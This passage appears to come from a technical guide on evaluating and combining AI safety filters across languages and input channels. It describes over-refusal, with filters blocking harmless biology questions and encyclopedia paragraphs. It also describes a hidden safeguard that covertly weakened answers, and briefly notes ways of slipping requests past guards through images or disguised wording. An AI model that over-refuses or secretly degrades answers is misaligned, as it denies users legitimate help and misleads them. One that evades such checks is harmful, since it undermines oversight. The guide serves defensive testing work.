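The operator can't bring the total below 20 by adding text-only filters, no matter how many. A single filter that reads photographs lowers the total more than any number of text-only filters.

PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard both did little better than guessing in Arabic in Sabadin and colleagues' test, so combining them would probably add little for Arabic speakers. It is better to combine either one with an English classifier run on translated text, because that classifier fails mainly when the translation is wrong. Guard models from different companies can also have the same gaps if their developers trained them on translations of the same English dataset.

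Each new layer should therefore check something the existing ones don't, such as the image itself, a translation, the model's answer or its internal states. Cunningham and colleagues' cascade, for example, combines a probe on internal states with a classifier that processes the exchange. For the photographed Tagalog label, the health assistant could check a translation of the extracted text and then the English answer. If a blurry photograph made the first check fail, the second could still work as long as the answer named the medicine and dose.

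### Why most flags on real traffic may be wrong

Benchmarks contain a far larger share of harmful material than most applications receive. Lenin and colleagues' multilingual guard missed 7.5% of harmful answers and flagged 6.1% of harmless ones on a benchmark where 16.6% of answers were harmful. The table applies these rates to 10,000 answers, varying the share that are harmful.

| Share harmful | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
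|---|---|---|---|
| 16.6% | 1,536 | 509 | 75% |
| 1% | 93 | 604 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 609 | 1.5% |

The guard is equally accurate in every row, but when only one answer in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct at that rate, it could flag only about 0.09% of harmless answers.

This calculation is quicker with odds. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 92.5 / 6.1, or about 15. Odds of 1 to 999 become about 15 to 999, a probability of 1.5%. If a second check with the same error rates also flags the answer, and its errors are independent of the first check's, the odds rise to about 230 to 999, or 19%.

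If the application acted only when both checks agreed, it would flag about 46 of 10,000 answers instead of 619, but the miss rate would rise from 7.5% to about 14%. A more accurate second check would miss fewer harmful answers.

### Why one threshold treats languages differently

A filter's scores can be higher or lower in some languages than in others, as the toxicity classifier's were in Sabadin and colleagues' test. Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct much of this shift.

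Sometimes the filter also separates harmful from harmless text less well in some languages. Lenin and colleagues used one rule for all 17 languages, and their guard's false-alarm and miss rates were 4.7% and 4.6% in English but 12.8% and 22.2% in Hindi. Both rates were higher in Hindi, whereas a shift in scores alone would have raised one and lowered the other. Changing the threshold for Hindi would therefore reduce one type of error only by increasing the other.

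A rough calculation of the tradeoff assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow bell curves of the same width. Lowering the Hindi threshold until the miss rate matched the English 4.6% would then raise false alarms to about 41%, and raising it until false alarms matched the English 4.7% would raise misses to about 41%. Neither setting would give Hindi speakers a service comparable to the English one, so the operator needs a better check for Hindi, such as checking a translation.

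Separate thresholds also require the application to identify the language of each message. If a message mixes Hindi and English, the application can use the stricter of the two thresholds. The operator should choose each threshold on one set of messages and test it on another, because a threshold can work better on the messages used to choose it than on new ones. When Lenin and colleagues did this with their English guard, the average F1 was 83.6 on the answers used to choose the rule and 83.3 on new ones. The gap was small because they had 12,347 answers, so an operator with fifty Tagalog messages should expect a larger one.

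#### Adding a middle verdict

With two thresholds, the application can refuse messages with high scores, pass those with low scores and handle the rest in a third way. If it refuses the middle group too, the filter just becomes stricter, as when Sabadin and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as a flag.

Google's Model Armor offers three threshold settings instead of a numerical score. "High" flags only near-certain violations, "Medium and above" also flags likely ones, and "Low and above" flags even slight signs of a violation. Google Cloud advises against "Low and above" for general harm categories because it would block too much harmless content. It also recommends separate settings for requests and answers.

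An operator could run one set of filters at "High" to trigger refusals and another at "Medium and above" to trigger a closer check. But the names don't correspond to published error rates, so the operator has to measure how each setting performs in each language.

#### Escalating to a slower check or a person

Sending requests with mid-range scores to a slower model doesn't always work better than changing the threshold. *CT0* (2026), which presents a cybersecurity model, tested this on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all worded adversarially.

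| Arrangement | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast check, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast check, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Fast check, with scores from 0.3 to 0.7 sent to a slower model | 94.4% | 14.8% |

The third arrangement ran the slower model on about 34% of requests, yet did no better overall than the fast check with a threshold of 0.2, and their false alarms differed by only about three requests. The figures are puzzling, because if everything below 0.3 passes, escalation can't catch more than the 88.9% that scored above that threshold. On a smaller sample, the slower model alone caught 96.7% with the same false-alarm rate as the third arrangement. Before adding escalation, an operator should compare it with simply changing the threshold.

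A threshold also requires a score that reflects how likely a decision is to be correct. In *SilentCall*, one judge model gave a confidence of 0 for one correct block and 0.95 for two equally correct ones, so a threshold on its confidence would be useless.

Human reviewers can use context and local knowledge that a filter lacks, but they can't review every flag. At the rates above, a service with 10,000 answers a day, of which ten are harmful, would produce about 619 flags. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take more than 20 hours a day and find about nine harmful answers. If a second automatic check reduced the flags to 46, the review would take about an hour and a half. Most chat users won't wait even that long, so human review is better for changing the rules and reversing bad decisions than for deciding live requests.

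| Option | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold for each language | Scores that run too high or low in a language | Poor separation of harmful and harmless text | Labelled messages in each language |
| A middle verdict | Outright refusals of borderline requests | Mistakes with very high or low scores | A suitable response for the middle group |
| A slower check | Errors near the threshold | Harmful requests that score too low to reach it | Delay and computing time |
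| A person | Cases that depend on context | Large volumes and urgent requests | Staff who read the language |

For Hindi, the health assistant could lower the first check's threshold and send the additional flagged messages to a classifier that reads an English translation. This would catch more harmful messages without refusing everyone the first check flagged.

### How false alarms grow with the length of the input

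False alarms add up across the paragraphs of a long document, as they do across overlapping windows. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless paragraph with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless paragraphs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, that chance is 1% for ten paragraphs, 9.5% for a hundred and 64% for 1,024. A filter that rejects the whole input after any flag would therefore reject most harmless inputs of 1,024 paragraphs.

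Potash (September 2026) encountered this problem in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* while testing six models on a guessing game that required reading up to 1,024 opening paragraphs from English Wikipedia. Moonshot's filter rejected inputs of 512 and 1,024 paragraphs, and Z.ai's rejected inputs of 1,024. Both services are hosted in China. Smaller sets passed, and the error messages didn't identify the paragraphs responsible.

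Potash found the offending paragraphs by repeatedly splitting the text in half and resubmitting it. With one such paragraph and a consistent filter, ten rounds of halving would have been enough. Moonshot's filter took 105 calls, partly because there were three offending paragraphs and partly because its results varied. It blocked one prompt ten times in a row after passing it twice, so Potash counted a prompt as passing only after it had passed three times in a row.

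The three paragraphs described a class of Taiwanese frigates, the purged Chinese intellectual Luo Longji and the Hong Kong activist Simon Cheng, whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. Z.ai's filter also rejected the paragraph on Cheng. The search on Z.ai stopped once the input passed without that paragraph, so it isn't clear whether the filter would have blocked the other two.

Politics is the obvious explanation for the blocking, but the paragraph on Cheng also mentions an accusation, which he denies, that he solicited prostitutes. Deleting the sentence with that accusation made the paragraph pass Z.ai's filter, but the same sentence described his detention, so the test doesn't show whether the accusation or the detention, or both, triggered the filter. If a provider intends to block such subjects, the filter worked as designed, though it still fails users who want encyclopedia articles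 summarized.

Three paragraphs in 1,024 is about 0.3%. At that rate, about a quarter of random 100-paragraph selections from the same encyclopedia would contain at least one false alarm. Real documents usually stick to one subject, so false alarms will be rarer in most of them and much more common in, say, a textbook on poisons.

For very long inputs, running a second check on flagged paragraphs is more practical than making the filter more lenient. To keep false alarms to 1% of 1,024-paragraph inputs, the filter alone would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 paragraphs, which would be hard even to measure. If a second check cleared 95% of the false alarms in the example with a 0.1% rate, the share of inputs with a false alarm would fall from 64% to about 5%. The application can then leave out only the paragraphs that both checks flag and tell the user which ones it left out.

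### What to do after a flag

Refusing is the simplest response, but it doesn't help a user who was flagged by mistake. The application can instead give a limited answer. For the overdose rule, it could state the maximum dose from the leaflet and a poison centre's number, without discussing dangerous quantities.

A guardrail can also hand flagged requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic's did when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and Anthropic's apps notified the user of the switch. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. Since August, flagged biology requests have gone to Opus 5.

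This works when the danger comes from the stronger model's extra ability. It wouldn't help much with questions about overdoses, because a weaker model can also state how many tablets are dangerous.

#### Complaints about Fable 5's safeguards

Rates varied widely between users around the 5% average. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers saw the fallback on about 8% of tasks in one set of tests and refusals on about 35% in another. In *Permission Denied* (2026), Opus answered at least one request in 27.6% of 801 trials of a coding agent, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic had reported for the same benchmark. Opus handled 29.9% of all requests in those trials. The flags must have been concentrated in certain tasks, because flags spread randomly at that rate would have appeared in nearly every trial with more than a few requests.

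Developers who used Claude Fable 5 through the API received a refusal when a request was flagged, unless they had turned on the fallback to Opus. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), which used the API, reports that the model refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about diagnosing rare diseases and that Opus answered none of the refused ones. An operator who builds on such a model should check this setting and record which model wrote each answer.

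The fallback can preserve much of the stronger model's value. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026), safety refusals lowered Fable 5's score on a harmless reasoning test by about 16%. With the fallback on, it scored about 0.92, compared with 0.74 for Opus 4.8 alone. But a replacement model can have strict filters of its own. In a pilot, Opus 5 refused all 27 questions of one type, even when the researchers explained that they were running a benchmark. The operator should also test the replacement in the users' languages, since it may refuse too much or too little in a language such as Tagalog.

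Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard. If someone asked for help building advanced AI models, the system could make the answer less useful without telling them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible fallbacks frustrating but consistent, and argued that the hidden safeguard damaged trust.

Within days, Anthropic apologised and made this safeguard visible too. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. It warned Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers. The extra false alarms seem acceptable, because users who see a notice can look elsewhere instead of unknowingly relying on a weakened answer.

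### How strict to be

The best threshold depends on how much damage each error does. If missing a harmful request does damage H and wrongly acting on a harmless one does damage C, acting is worthwhile when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds C / (C + H). If H is 100 times C, the threshold is about 1%, so it would be worth acting on flags from the guard whose flags were right only 1.5% of the time. If H is only 20 times C, the threshold is about 5%, and a flag from that guard should lead to another check instead of a refusal.

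This is the best argument for strict settings when a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds another. The company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as what it calls a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only material within that margin.

Amazon researchers reported a bypass in June 2026. Anthropic puts it in this category because weaker models could find the same software flaws and produce the same demonstration exploit for one of them. A new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Strict settings can also let a company release a model sooner. Anthropic says waiting for better biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone.

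The main argument against strict settings is that their false alarms fall mostly on a few groups of users. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an anonymous tester, seconds0, found that Fable 5 blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, 11 of 15 on virology and none of 45 on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The test is too small to give reliable rates, but larger tests show the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.1% to 74.9%, while its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93.2% to 55.6%.

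Anthropic's later changes suggest that many of these false alarms were avoidable. Its rewritten rules removed most of the biology fallbacks, although it still diverts questions on toxicology, virology and molecular design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos, the same model without some of the safeguards. A hospital using the health assistant could likewise give fuller answers about overdoses to its pharmacists when they sign in.

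A gentler response also makes a strict threshold easier to justify, because it lowers C. The health assistant could flag possible overdose questions at a low score and reply with the leaflet's maximum dose and the poison centre's number. A parent asking an ordinary question about a child's dose would still get the answer.

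## Testing coverage by language and by channel

An operator can't look up most of the error rates it needs for setting thresholds and combining layers. Vendors' language lists come without miss rates, and public tests rarely go beyond typed text. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks and found that 34 contained only text. The operator therefore has to run its own test:

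1. Make a grid of the languages and input channels that users rely on, with one cell for each combination.
2. Have native speakers write harmful cases in each language, along with harmless cases that resemble them.
3. Put the cases into each channel, for example by photographing them, recording them or placing them in a document.
4. Run each layer alone on every case, then run the complete application.
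5. Calculate the miss rate and the false-alarm rate in every cell.
6. Fix the worst cells, and repeat the test after each update.

### Reading the grid

The table shows part of such a grid for the health assistant's input filter. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate, in percent. All the figures are invented.

| Language | Typed text | Photograph | Document | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
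| English | 8 / 5 | 10 / 6 | 31 / 5 | 9 / 6 |
| Spanish | 9 / 6 | 10 / 7 | 33 / 6 | 11 / 7 |
| Hindi | 12 / 8 | 47 / 8 | 35 / 9 | 100 / 0 |

The filter misses about a third of the harmful documents in every language, so the cause is probably document length. Checking documents in segments should help. Photographs are a problem only in Hindi. The filter handles typed Hindi fairly well, so the most likely cause is text recognition software that reads Devanagari badly.

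The Hindi voice cell looks like the results of the text-only guards given requests as images. A filter that flags nothing, harmful or harmless, is probably not receiving the content. The operator should check whether Hindi transcripts reach the filter before paying for a better one.

Testing each layer separately shows which one to fix. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because it is often unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model or from the filters around it. The health assistant's operator could test the input filter alone, the model with all filters off, and the answer filter on a stored set of safe and unsafe answers. It should keep the result for each case as well as the totals, so it can count the cases that two layers both miss.

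The last test run should go through the same app or website that people use, because only that run can show whether the application drops files or treats errors as passes.

### Writing the cases

Translating an English test set is the cheapest way to cover other languages, but the translations need checking. Mustafa and Wu report that LinguaSafe's developers found errors in 71% of the benchmark's Bengali translations and 36% of its Malay ones. Having a language model rewrite the translations and people correct them reduced these rates to 12% and 3%.

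Accurately translated test prompts can still be unlike anything users write. In tests with IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese. Translated tests can also cover the wrong subjects. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that a health test translated from English may contain few of the questions about tuberculosis that people in India ask.

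Whether a case is harmful also depends on local law. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies, led by Singapore's. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts to test two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The Cantonese set included a case about infringing the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the reviewers who judged the answers were Canadian, and that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) avoids this problem by deriving 25 kinds of harm for each country from its institutions, platforms and laws.

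Translated cases can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* calls its own rates of unsafe answers a lower bound on the grounds that translation makes systems look safer. But Deng and colleagues found slightly more unsafe answers with machine translations than with human ones.

Collecting prompts from native speakers doesn't guarantee a good test either. AraSafe collected prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of them came from Egypt. Cases in one language may also be easier than those in another. In a hate speech competition, the best system scored an F1 of 0.85 in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, and 0.81 in English. The organisers partly attribute this to easier cases and more consistent labels in the Bodo data.

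The operator can keep the languages comparable by giving all its writers the same list of situations, such as "a parent asks for a child's maximum daily dose". Each writer then phrases the question as someone they know would. The matching harmful case might come from a person who seems to be planning an overdose. A Tagalog speaker can judge whether the wording is natural, but a pharmacist should check which quantities are dangerous. The Forum likewise says that high-risk tests need both native fluency and subject expertise.

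Checking translated harmful requests can be unpleasant, so Zhang, Patel and colleagues gave the native speakers who did this advance warning and let them stop at any time.

Many public tests leave out harmless cases. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's review, seven ignored false alarms and only five measured them systematically. One type of filter, for example, blocks text that is statistically unusual according to a model, on the theory that attacks look strange. In one of the reviewed studies, such filters would have looked excellent on a test with only harmful cases, but they blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages.

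Eighteen of the 27 benchmarks also covered neither dialects nor code-switching. These counts are approximate, because a second reviewer rescored 12 of the 37 works and matched the first reviewer exactly on only 51% of the scores. The reviewers then tightened the definitions and rescored the whole set. The health assistant's grid should have separate rows for romanised Hindi and for Hindi mixed with English, since a good result in Devanagari is weak evidence of a good result in either.

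An operator that can afford only translated test prompts should at least check a sample of the translations. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) scored all 650 translated prompts per language automatically and had native speakers rate 50 of them.

### How many cases each cell needs

A small test can miss a large problem. Power, the usual measure of this, is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which all languages but one had an error rate of 10%. For 80% power, they needed about 200 cases per language when the remaining language had a rate of 20%, and about 800 when it had a rate of 15%.

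These sample sizes apply separately to the harmful and harmless cases in each combination of language and channel. Ten languages, four channels and two kinds of case make 80 groups, so the full test has 16,000 cases at 200 per group and 64,000 at 800.

The same question can be typed, photographed, recorded and pasted into a document, so 16,000 test runs need only 4,000 written cases. If a writer finishes ten an hour, the writing takes 400 hours. Mustafa and Wu report that one project paid professional translators, who also adapted the texts culturally, between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, the writing would cost between $7,600 and $21,600, not including checking. Reusing cases also makes channels easier to compare, although each channel needs a few cases of its own, such as a photograph of loose tablets for the image channel.

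An operator with less money can begin with 50 cases in each group, which is enough to find a group where the filter fails badly, such as Hindi voice. If the filter misses all 50 harmful cases, the true miss rate is almost certainly above 90%. The operator can then add cases where many people use the channel or where an error would do the most damage. The Forum suggests a similar approach to languages, with thorough coverage of the most important ones, basic coverage of others and a minimum level of safety for the rest.

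Every rate should come with an interval that shows how uncertain it is. Sabadin and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and rates near zero. For an observed error rate p in n cases, the 95% interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a filter misses 20 of 200 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 6.6% to 14.9%. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 24% of one type of Yoruba request. The sample had only 25 answers, six of them unsafe, so the interval runs from about 12% to 43%. No Yoruba speaker had checked those six.

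Even 200 harmless cases can't show that false alarms are rare enough for real traffic. If the filter flags none of them, its false-alarm rate could still be 1.9%, or 190 wrong flags per 10,000 harmless messages. To measure lower rates, the operator can run the filter on real messages in log-only mode. When nearly all messages are harmless, the share that the filter flags is close to its false-alarm rate. Harmless messages written to resemble sensitive ones are still necessary to test the filter on the hardest harmless cases.

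### Gaps between languages that arise by chance

Once the grid is full, people will compare the best language with the worst. Some gap will appear even if the filter works equally well in every language. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, that Sabadin and colleagues found in simulations where all languages had a true error rate of 10%.

| Languages compared | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
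|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

If the true rate is 10% in all ten languages and each is tested with 100 cases, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by 9.2 points on average, purely by chance. Each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 points, and the highest and lowest of ten such rates are on average about 3.1 standard errors apart. Halving this gap takes four times as many cases per language.

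The bootstrap, a common way to put an interval around a result, fails for the gap between the highest and lowest rates. It repeatedly draws new samples from the test results and recalculates the gap. Because the gap can never be negative, the interval never included zero in simulations where the true gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so only 64% to 76% of the time.

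A permutation test is a better way to check whether a gap between languages is due to chance. The operator pools all the results, randomly reassigns them to the languages while keeping the number per language the same, and recalculates the gap. After several thousand rounds, the average gap is the gap to expect from chance. If only 1% of the rounds produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

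Sabadin and colleagues applied this test to their five systems in eleven languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard model, false-alarm rates differed by 11.2 points between the best and worst languages, slightly less than the 11.6 expected by chance, so they give no reason to think the model treats any language worse. Miss rates differed by 68.6 points, compared with 23.5 expected by chance, which clearly suggests that it does treat some languages worse.

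The expected gap in misses is so large because cases built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. The roughly 140 hateful cases per language came from about 20 templates, which made the expected gap about 1.7 times what it would be with independent cases. Those 140 cases therefore gave about as much information as 50 independent ones. An operator that generates ten versions of each question should keep all ten together when it shuffles cases in the permutation test. Adding new situations will improve the test more than adding versions of existing ones.

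### Separating the guard's work from the model's

When the complete application refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from either the guard or the model. Most test reports credit the guard with all refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted the two kinds of refusal separately for WildGuard, a text-only guard, placed in front of two open models. They used 100 harmful requests in three conditions that differed in what the guard could read.

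| What the guard read | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share | Can it happen in deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence, with the request in an image | 0 | All | 0% | Yes |
| A disguised request, as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | Yes |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% | No |

The last condition exists only in a test, because a real guard never receives the plain version of a disguised request. But a results table would usually describe all three conditions the same way.

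The tester can count blocks and model refusals separately with no extra work. A block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so exact copies of that message count as blocks, and the tester can look for refusals among the remaining answers. On a hosted model, those refusals may include blocks by the provider's own filter, which is one reason the researchers used open models.

Counting the guard's refusals separately from the model's can show that an application is less robust than it seems. In tests of one model with requests sent as images, the application refused 91 of 100 with a text-only guard and all 100 with a guard that reads images. The text-only guard produced none of the 91 refusals, while the image-reading guard produced 99 of the 100. An operator that kept the text-only guard but switched to a less cautious model could lose most of its protection.

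The share of requests a guard blocks doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused them anyway. To measure that, the operator also has to test the model without the guard. One of the two models gave harmful answers to 57 of 100 disguised requests without a guard and 48 with one, so the guard's real benefit was 9 points. When the test gave the guard the plain requests, harmful answers fell to 1, an apparent benefit of 56 points. Across the two models and two kinds of disguise, the real benefit was 9 to 20 points and the apparent benefit was 38 to 59.

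Test software often stores the plain request next to the version it sends, which makes it easy to give the filter the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test tools and a popular benchmark and found that all of them store requests in a way that makes this error likely, though they found no published score that it had inflated. The same error could occur in a test of languages or channels. If the software gives the filter the English original of a Tagalog case, or the stored text of a photographed label, the filter will seem to read Tagalog or photographs perfectly. Logging exactly what each layer received would reveal the error.

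Harmless requests also belong in this comparison. In another of the paper's experiments, the set-up that gave the fewest harmful answers on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

### Checking the automated judge

Testers can simply count a guard's blocks, but they need a way to judge whether the model's answers are harmful. With thousands of answers in ten languages, they usually use another language model as the judge. In the joint exercise, native speakers checked the judge's decisions and disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean, and 5% or less in each of the other four languages.

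Japanese has far more text available than Telugu, so an operator can't predict the judge's reliability from the amount of text available in a language. Some of the variation may also come from differences between the human reviewers, since each institute labelled its own languages, most languages had few reviewers, and a stricter team would have disagreed with the judge more often.

The judge and the reviewer most often disagreed about answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. One user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of a named person's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained the requirements for the sample. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the reviewer considered the answer an endorsement. Mistakes like the judge's make a model look safer than it is. The operator can tell the judge to ignore warnings and assess what the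 rest of the answer would help someone do, then check whether this reduces the disagreements.

The participants also added a label for answers that were neither safe nor unsafe, such as nonsense. The label matters most in low-resource languages, where a garbled answer could otherwise pass as safe.

Other evidence on judges is mixed. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies in which judges agreed poorly with people in Bengali, Odia, Marathi and Punjabi. Another study it reviews found that judges were inconsistent across languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement of over 92% between a judge and people on 1,280 samples in ten languages.

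A high agreement rate can still be misleading. If 8% of answers are harmful, a judge that labels every answer safe agrees with people 92% of the time but misses all the harmful ones. An average over ten languages can also hide poor agreement in one of them. The Forum advises testers to validate the judge separately in each language and to report how much human raters disagree.

Native speakers can check the judge's labels without reading every answer. Suppose the judge labels 900 of 1,000 Tagalog answers safe and 100 harmful. Reviewers read all 100 answers labeled harmful and confirm 90. They also read a random 100 of the 900 labeled safe and find 8 harmful ones, for an estimated 72 in the whole group. The estimated total is therefore 162 harmful answers, compared with the judge's 100. If reviewers had read only the answers labeled harmful, they would have missed the estimated 72 that the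 judge labeled safe.

When *Who Pays More for Safety?* translated answers into English before judging them, its overall measure hardly changed, but the correlation between individual results was only about 0.8. Translation may therefore be good enough for comparing languages but not for deciding whether a particular answer was harmful.

### Using other people's tests

Published results can help an operator decide which cells to test first. The most striking results in Mustafa and Wu's review come from RabakBench, a benchmark built for Singapore. WildGuard's F1 was 0.79 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 0.02 in Tamil. Amazon's guardrails scored 0.67 in Singlish and less than 0.001 in Chinese. The older tier of Amazon's content filters doesn't support Chinese and the newer one does, so the Chinese score may not reflect the current product's performance. An operator should check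 which version a test used before relying on its results.

English results are an especially poor guide to performance in other languages. On *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, every family of guard models scored highest when tested in English. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model reached an F1 of 0.97 in English, which the paper calls a deceptive ceiling.

The joint exercise found smaller differences in the models' own behaviour. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of English. On privacy, answers in English were worse than those in several other languages. Both models are now old, so the exercise is more useful for its methods than for its results. It also covered only text. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"*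 describes a later exercise that tested agents for information leaks, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Those tests are closer to what an operator needs for tool results.

The Forum's brief cites commitments that AI companies made at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit in India* (2026), the participants agreed to work with governments on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages. The commitments are voluntary and don't prescribe methods, so a company's signature doesn't show that it has tested its filter in Tagalog. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitments but want independent testers and published results.

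An operator can ask a vendor for test results by language and channel before buying a guardrail. Useful results would include the false positive and false negative rates for each language and channel, the number of test cases, who wrote them, and the version and threshold tested. If the vendor has only an average, the operator should treat each language it supports as untested.

### Repeating the test

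A new filter version, model, threshold or upload format can change the results in any cell. Running the same cases before and after an update makes small changes easier to detect, because the difficulty of the cases stays the same. Suppose a filter misses 20 of 200 Tagalog cases before an update and 30 after it, with 12 cases newly missed and 2 newly caught. If the update had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. So 200 cases are enough to detect this 5-point decline, although detecting a 5-point difference between languages takes about 800.

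A model's answers vary between runs, so some cases will change even without an update. The operator should run the old version twice to measure this variation. The joint exercise repeated its tests three times in English and twice in Japanese, and found the results consistent enough to use a single run. It still recommends repeated runs in every language.

Test cases also become less reliable over time. Developers may train a filter on them, directly or through the English originals of translated cases, and the filter will then do better on the test than on new messages. The Forum recommends protecting test sets and refreshing them regularly. The health assistant's operator could withhold half its cases from the people who tune the filter, and every few months replace some of them with new ones based on users' complaints and missed requests. It should rewrite those messages so that they don't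 identify anyone, and run the old and new cases together once so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a decline in the filter.
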